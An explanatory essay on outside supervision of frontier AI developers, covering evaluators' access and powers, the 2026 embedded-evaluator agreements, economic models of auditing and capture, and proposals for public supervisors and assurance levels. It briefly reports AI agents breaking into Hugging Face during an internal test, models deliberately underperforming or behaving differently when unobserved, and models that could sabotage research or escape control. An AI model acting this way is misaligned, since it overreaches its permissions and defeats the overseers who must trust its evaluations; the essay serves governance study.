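# Outside oversight of AI companies' internal operations with minimal interference

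## Who the outside supervisors are and what they may do

An outside supervisor is a person or body, public or private, that watches a company's internal operations without belonging to its management. Financial auditors do this for listed companies. Bank regulators station examiners inside large banks, and courts appoint monitors to check that a company follows the terms of a settlement. The practice is old. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the German TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

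A similar trade has grown up around the frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the people in it work for small research organisations and call themselves evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Six names recur:

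- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and investigates incidents in which they misbehave.
- Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models.
- Goodfire is a research lab that specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes.
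- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.
- AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) works on how to audit AI companies; Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, has headed it since its launch in January 2026.

Governments take part as well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release.

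### Access and powers

A supervisor's access is what it may see, such as records, systems, models, meetings and staff, and its powers are what it may do with that access. A supervisor can have much of one and little of the other. A medicines regulator can forbid the sale of a drug after reading a dossier that the manufacturer put together, while a visitor with a desk and a company laptop may see nearly everything but have no say in decisions. Minimal interference means giving supervisors wide access and few powers, so that the company goes on making its own decisions.

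The powers form a ladder, from the mildest to the harshest:

1. Observe. An investor's board observer sits in on directors' meetings and has no vote.
2. Ask. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk in 2025, it put written questions to the company and interviewed key employees.
3. Comment privately. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but needs the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
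4. Publish. METR may now publish its findings on Anthropic's risks and practices without a company veto, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, meaning the removal of certain information before publication.
5. Delay. Competition authorities make companies wait before they complete a large merger. In AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would oblige developers to submit models to CAISI before release; CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could ship it once a deadline had passed.
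6. Veto. A medicines regulator has this power over new drugs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to have it over dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June.
7. Punish. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" of the company's AI systems, as told in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An attorney general has to win in court first, so the power is partly borrowed.

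A supervisor can hold a higher power without holding the lower ones. Prosecutors, for example, punish companies they have never visited. Some bodies with a high power are not outside supervisors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model's release, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, but it is a committee of OpenAI's own board.

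Publishing is the strongest power a supervisor can have while the company still makes every decision itself, so it is the limit of minimal interference. None of the weaker powers lets anyone besides the company learn what the supervisor thinks, which probably explains why so much of the bargaining in 2026 concerned publishing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people close to the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it sought no right to approve whole reports.

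The most basic of four further choices that shape a supervisor's work is who appoints it. Companies currently pick their own evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic has proposed a rating and assignment system for a future law, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

Payment can also compromise a supervisor. Koivula and Tlaie recall Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud. AI already has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic pays for the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Refusing fees doesn't fully solve the problem. METR takes no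 payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, yet it has disclosed that this, together with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to stay cordial with them. An evaluator whose work depends entirely on access can lose its business by offending the companies that grant it. Capture, the drift of a supervisor towards the interests or outlook of the company it supervises, can start with this dependence as easily as with payment.

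How often supervisors inspect matters more for AI than it did for boilers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want periodic deep reviews of slow-changing areas such as governance, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Actual reviews have been short. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, while a voluntary standard among evaluators describes 20 as often necessary.

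Brundage and colleagues propose sending the supervisor's full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, with a redacted version for the public. In its work at OpenAI, Goodfire's main readers will be the company's own researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than a supervisor, though it will also publish some findings.

### What there is to watch, and why product tests miss it

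Much of what matters inside an AI company is how it allocates resources such as compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. OpenAI once pledged at least 20% of its compute to safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* recounts that Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had left the company, said it had not kept the promise, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reaffirmed the pledge. An outsider without the allocation records cannot tell whether Leike was right. Budget records matter for the same reason, since a company can announce a safety programme and leave it short of staff or money.

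Supervisors should also watch transfers of money and assets between a parent company, its subsidiaries and its partners, because these can change who controls the technology or who profits from it. They should also watch model files, which can be copied, because a thief who obtains the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) has the model itself. Brundage and colleagues include such theft in one of the four kinds of risk that they say an audit should cover.

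Oversight can also cover a company's decisions about what to train, which safeguards to use, when to release a model, and whether to use it internally first. Companies often use their models internally before any public release, a practice called internal deployment, and their rules for it can be limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment of the gravest risks to released models, but only "in some cases" to models in internal use. Some commitments concern the reasoning behind a decision. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, they secured 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. To check that, someone would have to read board papers or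 talk to directors.

Until recently, outside assessment of AI mostly meant testing models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as "evaluations conducted on frontier models". The US government's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI likewise let it evaluate new models before their release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These evaluators give a model questions or tasks and score its answers. The results can show whether the model helps with a cyberattack, but not how much compute went to safety, who overruled whom before the launch, or what the company does with a stronger, unreleased model.

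Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation. They give several reasons to expect product tests to become less informative over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems in-house. As systems grow more complicated, with several models working together, an outsider can learn less from the final output about how the system produced it. And a capable model may perform badly on purpose. People inside the companies also worry about models that behave differently under test. NPR quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

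In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI later found, according to Tom's Guide, that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the production ChatGPT setup. A tester with access only to the product would have seen very little of this behavior.

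### Why keep the powers few

Companies' favourite argument against giving outside supervisors a say over each release is speed. They present outside evaluators as a guardrail that need not slow development, whereas releases could easily end up waiting for a supervisor's approval. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the related point that a compulsory test before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. However, people disagree about whether delay is a drawback at all. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in an essay whose main argument is that the industry should slow down, though he wanted agreements between companies and governments, rather than the evaluators, to bring that about.

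Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to limit outside supervisors' powers than it seems, because leaks depend on what supervisors see and publish, not on whether they can veto a launch. The companies fear that evaluators will carry proprietary knowledge to rivals, and they have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, or barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Evaluators also take their own precautions, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels. Secrecy is only an indirect reason to limit supervisors' powers, and only if a company will show more to someone who cannot stop a launch.

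Responsibility seems to me a stronger ground.

The argument from responsibility is stronger. A supervisor that approves a release shares the blame if the release goes wrong, and the company can point to the approval in its defence. If the supervisor only watches and reports, the company stays answerable for what it did.

Outside supervisors may also know too little to judge which projects should go ahead. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. In AI, even insiders are often unsure what they are looking at. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside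 researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, conceded afterwards that good approaches for understanding many agents working together were lacking. A supervisor who was equally unsure would block some harmless projects and approve some dangerous ones.

However, an outside supervisor without power may change nothing. The company can choose the evaluator, set the scope, read the findings and carry on as before, while the evaluator's name reassures the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

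Brundage and colleagues, however, credit the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is encouraging, but a company has its own reasons to fix a flaw in a product it is about to sell. The fixes are weak evidence of how it would respond to a finding that meant giving up a launch or a large training run. Brundage and colleagues also hold that auditing needs real standards and strong incentives to comply with them. On that view, a supervisor with few powers relies on others to act, such as customers, insurers, courts and legislators, and they can act only on what they get to read.

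### From papers to practice, September to November 2026

For years, outside oversight of AI companies was mostly a proposal. The blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* noted in May 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. *Frontier AI Auditing* set out a full auditing scheme in January 2026.

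On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems, in a post that The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduces. This means roughly the access a staff member doing similar work would have, including internal tools and conversations with colleagues. An outsider who works inside the company with this access for a period is called an embedded evaluator, or an "embedded assessor" in OpenAI's usage. Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Within days Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. At the end of the month executives of six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

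METR published its terms on 14 October, asking for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. A day later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged the access "nothing like employee level", and pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The same month, Amodei (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

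## What economic theory says about a watcher with few powers

The simplest model of outside oversight is the inspection game, in which a company decides whether to break a rule and a supervisor decides whether to look. The company gains G from a breach. The supervisor audits with probability p, an audit uncovers the breach with probability d, and the company loses L if the breach is uncovered. A company that breaks the rule therefore loses p × d × L on average, and a company that cares only about money complies when this is greater than G.

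Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping safety tests it had promised to run, but would lose $400 million if this came out. If an audit has a 50% chance of uncovering the omission, audits must take place more than 25% of the time to deter the developer. If an audit has only a 10% chance, even constant auditing isn't enough, because the expected loss is only $40 million. The table gives the lowest audit frequency that deters the breach, for this loss and for one twice as large.

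| Chance that an audit uncovers the breach (d) | Audit frequency needed if L = $400m | Audit frequency needed if L = $800m |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | impossible | 62.5% |

More access raises d, the chance that an audit catches a violation. An outsider who can only query the finished model has almost no chance of noticing that a test never ran, while one who can read the test logs and compute records and talk to the engineers in private has a good chance. An embedded evaluator also raises p, the chance of an audit, close to 100%, because the audit is effectively continuous.

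Publication and sanctions can raise L, the penalty for being caught. If a supervisor may only comment privately, L is whatever penalty the company's directors impose on its managers. They may impose none, in which case no amount of access deters anybody. Publication lets customers, insurers, investors and prosecutors add to L, but the supervisor can't set the amount. If a damning report cost the developer $100 million instead of $400 million, even a permanent auditor would need a better than even chance of finding the skipped tests to deter the developer from skipping them.

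The supervisor also responds to incentives. Suppose an audit costs it $1 million and catching a breach is worth $20 million to it. It will audit only if it expects enough breaches to justify the cost. If the company always complied, the supervisor would stop auditing, and the company would then start to cheat. Neither side can therefore keep to one choice, and in equilibrium each is indifferent between its options. With d at 50% and L at $400 million, the supervisor audits 25% of the time and the company cheats 10% of the time. If L doubles, the supervisor audits half as often and the company cheats as often as before. If d falls to 25%, the company cheats 20% of the time. So when the supervisor is free to cut back, heavier penalties lead to fewer audits rather than less cheating, whereas better access does reduce cheating. I find this a stronger argument for wide access than the usual one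 about transparency, though it depends on the supervisor not having committed to a fixed audit schedule.

### Checking the report that lets the company off

Audits are expensive, so a supervisor would like to know which ones it can skip. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied agreements in which only one party knows how a risky venture turned out, such as a loan to a borrower whose income varies. The lender can learn the true income only through an audit, which the borrower pays for in the model. They agree beforehand on what the borrower will pay the lender and when an audit will take place. Townsend proved that, if audits can't be random, the best agreement requires them only when income falls below some cut-off. Above it, the borrower pays a fixed sum.

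A lender needs to check a borrower's earnings only when he says he can't pay in full, because a borrower who pays in full gains nothing by lying about them. If he owes $100 million, he pays $100 million whether he earned $130 million or $300 million. A borrower who says he earned only $60 million could save money by lying, so the lender checks. Ordinary debt works this way, with bankruptcy as the audit. So does insurance with a deductible, where small losses never lead to a claim and the insurer verifies only the large ones.

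Townsend's lender checks bad reports because those excuse the borrower from paying in full. By the same logic, a supervisor of AI companies should check the reports that would release a company from a burden, and these are not always the bad ones. A developer that reports a dangerous capability takes on burdens, such as extra safeguards or a later launch, so the supervisor can accept that report. It should check a report that the model is harmless, because that report lets the developer avoid those burdens. A company that says it could not spare the compute it had pledged to safety is closer to Townsend's borrower, and the supervisor should check that claim because it would excuse the company from its pledge.

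Townsend also found that a different rule can work better than his own. In an example with one good and one bad outcome, auditing only some of the bad reports, chosen at random, leaves both parties better off than auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit keeps the borrower honest and the parties save the cost of the audits that don't happen. The more a liar stands to lose, the rarer the audits can be, and if the possible loss has no limit, the chance of an audit can be brought close to zero. He mentions bank examinations and tax audits as real cases with a random element. A supervisor could sample a company's money transfers in the same way.

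These savings depend on assumptions that fit AI companies badly. Townsend's model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, so d is 100%. Evaluators of AI models can't promise nearly that much, particularly if a capable model may perform badly on purpose. The model also assumes that both parties know in advance how likely each outcome is, but nobody has reliable odds for what the next AI model will be able to do. Finally, it assumes that the parties keep to their agreement. Once a borrower has told the truth, an audit wastes money, so a lender who is free to cancel it will be tempted to. When borrowers realise this, they start lying again. A supervisor that wants to audit rarely therefore has to commit itself to carrying out the audits it plans, even if they look pointless when the time comes.

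### Who decides when the company knows more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects. Some would be disastrous, so neither would pick one blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because even his choice is better for her than no project. He then has real authority, although she holds the formal right to overrule him.

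A regulator with a veto but no knowledge is in the same position. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that push a superior towards rubber-stamping, including too many subordinates and too little time. When a product will soon be obsolete, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of checking, so she investigates only briefly. They add that a subordinate whose project would not suit her may propose it late to leave her less time, so a late proposal is itself suspicious. A developer that hands over its model a few days before launch may have no such motive, but the reviewer still has less time to check it.

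Someone without formal power can also gain real authority. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who gives up the right to overrule her subordinate. If she has studied the options and he has not, she suggests a project and he adopts it because he has nothing better. An evaluator with no vote can influence a company in the same way when it knows something that the company doesn't know but would want to act on. Specialists in biological weapons may well be in this position at an AI company. Their knowledge gives them no influence, however, over a company that understands the danger and wants to go ahead anyway.

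The model also contains the main theoretical argument against supervisors who can overrule their subordinates. Let E be the probability that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and b what the subordinate gains from having his favourite project. He puts in effort until the burden of a little more equals (1 − E) × b. The more often the superior is informed, the more often she overrules him, so his own research is worth less to him and he stops taking the initiative.

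The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Aghion and Tirole. Assume a simple cost of effort under which e equals 1 − E, and let the subordinate's favourite project be worth, on average, 75% as much to the superior as her own. If she never looks, he always finds a project and she gets 75% of the best possible result. If she learns the projects' worth 20% of the time, he makes less effort and she gets only 68%. In this example, she has to be informed more than two-thirds of the time before looking beats leaving him alone, even if looking takes her no effort.

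When a superior gives up the right to overrule her subordinate, he regains only part of his lost effort. Suppose she is informed 80% of the time. With the right to overrule, she reduces his effort to 20%. If she gives up that right, and her favourite project is worth 75% as much to him as his own, his effort rises to 40%. It rises no further because he can rely on her research instead of doing his own. A superior with few powers therefore reduces the subordinate's initiative less than one with many, but a superior who knows a lot still reduces it.

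Taking away a superior's right to overrule a subordinate can also make the subordinate more open. Aghion and Tirole work out when a subordinate will share information that makes the superior's research easier. If their interests are far apart, a subordinate who can be overruled withholds the information, while an independent one shares it because a well-informed superior can then only help him. When their interests are close, the result can reverse, and Aghion and Tirole doubt that an independent subordinate would always share in a richer model with money at stake. A more obvious difficulty in applying the result to AI companies is that the powerless superior in the model can only make suggestions, whereas an outside evaluator such as METR may publish what it learns, which gives a company much less reason to be open with it.

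Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, applied similar reasoning to company owners. Large shareholders who watch managers closely will intervene whenever they benefit from doing so. Each intervention may be sensible at the time, but managers who expect it fear losing the rewards of their work, so they show less initiative and put less into investments that no contract can specify. A discussion-paper version of the article treats scattered ownership as a commitment device, since small shareholders have little reason to monitor managers and so leave them some authority. Burkart and Panunzi (2006), in *Agency Conflicts, Ownership Concentration, and Legal Shareholder Protection*, later modelled how the law affects this tradeoff. Monitoring stops managers from enriching themselves at shareholders' expense but also discourages them, so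 shareholders may do best to limit monitoring or to pay managers more, depending on how well the law protects investors.

These are the strongest theoretical arguments for minimal interference, but they are about owners and bosses, who profit from the company's success and can overrule its managers. A nonprofit evaluator has neither that stake nor that power, so it should threaten initiative much less. It probably still poses some threat, since engineers who expect to read about their experiments in a public report may avoid the awkward ones.

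The arguments also assume that nobody knows beforehand which choice is right. Aghion and Tirole themselves say that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement, more checking always improves behaviour. The inspection game is a case of this kind, and so is much of what a supervisor would check at an AI company, such as whether the promised tests ran, whether the pledged compute went to safety, and whether a report to the board was true. I don't see what useful initiative a company loses when someone verifies these things. The worry about stifling initiative applies to open questions, such as which safety methods to pursue or how to design a training run.

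### Supervisors who side with the company

Townsend's model has no auditors, so it does not cover the risk that an auditor is dishonest. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) adds a supervisor between the person who wants the information and the person who does the work. In its main example, a worker makes parts, and a supervisor samples them and counts the faulty ones. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, so the supervisor can report fewer faults than he found.

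If the owner can see every payment between the other two, she can solve the problem cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and tying the worker's pay to the supervisor's report. This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, because the two gain by reporting whatever earns them the most together and splitting the money. In the example, the supervisor becomes useless and the owner would do better not to hire one. Tirole cautions that this result is extreme. If the owner can observe something else that reflects the quality of the work, she can tie the supervisor's pay to that and recover part of his value.

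Tirole notes that the secret reward can take forms other than a bribe, such as friendship, respect, a later job with the supervised firm, or the firm not criticising its supervisor in public. He cites the sociologist Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, which found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information about the shops from them. He suspects that regulators and the firms they supervise are natural partners, because a firm can easily tell whether its regulator is cooperating and the public can't. AI companies can offer jobs to an evaluator's staff, in addition to access to unreleased models, which METR already counts as a reason to stay on good terms with them.

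Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that the company may reward a supervisor for not looking. This is harder to catch than a false report because there is no finding to suppress. An evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope to keep its relationship with the company does something similar, even if everything in its report is true.

Paying the supervisor a fixed fee is necessary but not sufficient. It removes the supervisor's reason to flatter the company only if the company can't add to it, and a fee that the company sets, pays and may decline to renew is hardly fixed. It is better if someone who wants the truth pays, and better still if the pay depends partly on later checks of the supervisor's work, which researchers have since tried with pollution auditors in India. Tirole's answer to undetectable favours is to keep relationships short.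 He uses this reasoning to explain consulting firms, mobile corps of civil servants, and organisations' tendency to replace a supervisor's discretion with impersonal rules.

Rotation has a drawback that is missing from Tirole's model, because his supervisor sees the same amount however long he has been there. In practice, an evaluator needs months to learn where an AI company keeps its records and whom to ask. The d in the inspection game is the chance that the evaluator finds a breach multiplied by the chance that it then reports it, and a long posting raises the first chance but may lower the second. Tirole also notes that a supervisor who reports misconduct may be admitting that his own supervision was too weak to prevent it, a problem that gets worse with time. An evaluator who discovers an old breach after two years at a company would find it embarrassing to report. Rotating individual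 staff while keeping the same evaluating organisation would preserve some of the knowledge and bring in people with less reason to be embarrassed.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Most of these models have two or three parties, who bear all the costs. A careless AI developer may also harm people outside any contract, and p × d × L > G leaves out that harm. If G and L stay the same, a breach that would do $10 billion of damage is as tempting to the company as one that would do none, so someone has to make L reflect the damage. Townsend's savings have the same gap. Skipping audits is efficient for the lender and the borrower, but outsiders may bear the losses from a problem that an audit would have caught.

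Harm to outsiders changes the case for delegation even more. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior approves projects she doesn't understand only because the subordinate's favourite project leaves her better off than no project would. If the superior represents the public, this may be false, and it would then be sensible for her to refuse what she doesn't understand. In a footnote, they describe a version in which one of the projects that look worthwhile would harm the superior. Even when she knows nothing, she can withhold approval until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that his proposal isn't the harmful one. This is a good argument for giving outsiders a veto even if they understand little. However, it requires evidence that outsiders can verify, which may not exist yet for the most capable AI models. The economic models also treat lost initiative as a loss, but outsiders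 might benefit if companies showed less initiative in building dangerous systems.

Irreversible harm undermines deterrence in a different way. In the equilibrium of the inspection game above, the company still cheats 10% of the time. A tax authority can tolerate that because it can collect the unpaid tax later, but the theft of model weights can't be undone. Aghion and Tirole discuss an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate may start without permission and the superior can stop him afterwards. Stopping him has drawbacks for her, so she does it only when the stakes are high. This is an attractive form of minimal interference for most of what a company does, but it fails whenever stopping comes too late. For projects that could be very harmful, they point instead to ruling the project out beforehand if everyone knows what it would do, or keeping a veto that applies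 only in specified circumstances. Either would leave most decisions with the company, but both go beyond watching and publishing.

Penalties can also fail to deter a company when the harm it risks is larger than it could pay for. Suppose that skipping the tests saves $50 million and creates a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, and the company has only $400 million to lose. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss from lawsuits is at most 1% of $400 million, or $4 million, so it skips the tests. Larger fines don't help, because L can't exceed what the company has. The same limit rules out Townsend's very rare audits, which rely on enormous penalties.

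A watcher is more valuable here than in the ordinary case. If the company loses its $400 million for skipping the tests, whether or not a disaster follows, audits with a 50% chance of catching it need to happen only slightly more than a quarter of the time to deter it, as before. Because disasters are rare and ruinous, the penalty has to be for the breach, which is common enough to punish. Someone must therefore be able to see the breach before anything goes wrong.

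Another legal remedy is to make a second party pay. Aghion and Tirole cite the legal view that when someone can intervene directly in another's decisions, and the other can't pay for the damage, both should be liable. They report growing support among legal specialists for also considering who has real authority, so that directors, parent companies or creditors with only a few firms to oversee would bear more of the liability. Under such rules, a small nonprofit with a veto over a launch could be liable, yet able to pay even less than the developer. Governments and insurers can pay more, which makes them better candidates for any power to stop a project.

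## Proposals and laws for supervising AI developers

The most ambitious design for supervising frontier developers gives a government agency the power to stop a project. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, proposes giving public officials the right to gather information inside the companies and discretion over how to act on it. Other proposals rely on private auditors, or on an internal audit team whose work outsiders can use. US lawmakers have mostly turned to private auditors, though Illinois is the only state that requires developers to hire them.

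### A public supervisor

Under Wills's scheme, the law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervised developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results. If something in a report worried the supervisors, they could ask for more information, read internal documents, question employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They would not have to open a formal investigation first.

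At first, supervisors would mainly pass on good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found serious risks, they could delay a launch, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. These powers are among the most intrusive, so the design is not strictly minimal interference. It may come close in daily practice, because Wills wants governments to hold off on rigid rules until serious risks or evidence of wrongdoing appear. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, because supervisors would intervene only when the stakes were high.

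Wills's best argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows which rules would make AI development safe. A detailed statute could be out of date within a few years, but a government that waits for certainty will have no experts and no knowledge of what is happening inside the companies when something goes wrong. Supervisors gain expertise as they work. They would also learn about new capabilities before the companies announced them, and could follow how the companies use their own models, which product tests miss. Wills adds that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines this way, and that companies in those industries also know more than the officials who supervise them.

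Under a later version of the idea, dedicated continuous supervision, most of the supervisors' work would be light and constant. They would receive frequent reports on a few key variables and automated data from the company's own monitoring systems, and talk regularly with everyone from directors to specialists. Occasionally, they would study a single subject in depth. They would mostly check whether the company manages its risks well and leave the risks themselves to the company, but they might try to reproduce a safety test that gave a surprising result.

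Each company would have its own team of supervisors. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. A team that stays with one company learns how it works and whom to ask. The team doesn't need to be based there permanently, since most records can be sent electronically, but it should examine model weights on the company's premises to avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen. The supervisors would want whatever evidence the company's safety staff rely on, including the models' written reasoning and versions of the models without safeguards. They could probably do without the training algorithms, which are highly sensitive commercially and less useful for judging safety.

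Constant supervision matters most for internal deployment. Companies concentrate their safety tests around product releases, but a model could sabotage research, escape the company's control or be stolen long before release. Few industries could justify the expense of a permanent team for every company, but frontier AI can because only three to six American companies develop it. Teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would require 45 to 120 people in total. Bank supervisors usually cover such expenses by charging the banks fees.

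Supervisors who choose what to ask and how to respond could use that discretion arbitrarily. Banks and nuclear plants have agreed measures of risk, such as value at risk (an estimate of how much a bank could lose) and core damage frequency (how often an accident would damage a reactor's core). AI has nothing comparable. Supporters of supervision see this as another reason for flexibility, since legislators can't write good fixed rules without such measures either. That is true, but without agreed measures, a company that disagrees with its supervisor has no standard to appeal to. It would make sense to give supervisors wide discretion over what they examine and much less over what they forbid, and to require written reasons and allow an appeal whenever they delay a model.

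Wills concedes that supervisors may defer to an industry that knows more than they do and pays far better. Discretion makes capture harder to detect, because the public can't see what supervisors chose to overlook. Bank supervision offers several remedies, including rotating supervisors at least every five years, requiring a waiting period before they may join a supervised company, and reviewing the same issue at several companies at once. Simultaneous reviews look especially useful for AI, because even without an agreed measure of safety, a supervisor can still see that one developer's safeguards are weaker than another's.

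Even a large team depends on the company to select and summarise records, because there are far too many to read, and employees can always settle awkward matters in person without leaving a record. Other forms of oversight have the same weakness and less access to help them overcome it. Wills also worries that supervisors' knowledge would make them a target for hackers, and that legislators would keep adding duties until the agency neglected the gravest risks. Working on site reduces the hacking risk. A statute limiting the agency to a few risks and a few companies would help keep it focused, though legislators could later amend it.

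### Private audits and their levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise and agility. They want every audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to trust it.

- **AAL-1, limited assurance.** Auditors spend a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one AI system. They query several versions of the model, can switch off its safety filters, read some internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they take the company's statements largely on trust.
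- **AAL-2, moderate assurance.** Over several months, auditors see parts of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of compute allocation and decisions, and staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. This can expose negligence and cherry-picked results. It won't reveal a secret training run.
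- **AAL-3, high assurance.** Auditors stay for years, have full access to every model, and may examine any system, process or decision. They review major decisions as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment, unless the company has tampered with the monitoring equipment or conspired with others.
- **AAL-4, very high assurance.** Several independent teams monitor the company continuously on the assumption that it is trying to deceive them. They make unannounced inspections, use hardware and logs that reveal tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China.

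The lower two levels work well only if the company is basically honest. In terms of the inspection game, an AAL-1 audit has a fair chance of uncovering a careless breach but almost no chance of uncovering one that the company hides. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, so some of that year's best outside work was still at the lowest level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

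The levels are the most useful part of the proposal, because an outside review can easily sound more reassuring than it is. An insurer can do much more with a statement that auditors reproduced a company's safety tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure than with the news that a respected evaluator "worked with" the company. Readers can also tell from the level how much risk of an abstraction error remains.

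Private audits leave every decision with the company and can begin without a new law, but the company normally pays for them and may also choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Brundage has since suggested an industry fund, or a rule that companies pay for audits but do not select the auditor. Either would improve on the present arrangement, since Tirole's fixed salary keeps a supervisor honest only when the supervised party has no influence over that salary.

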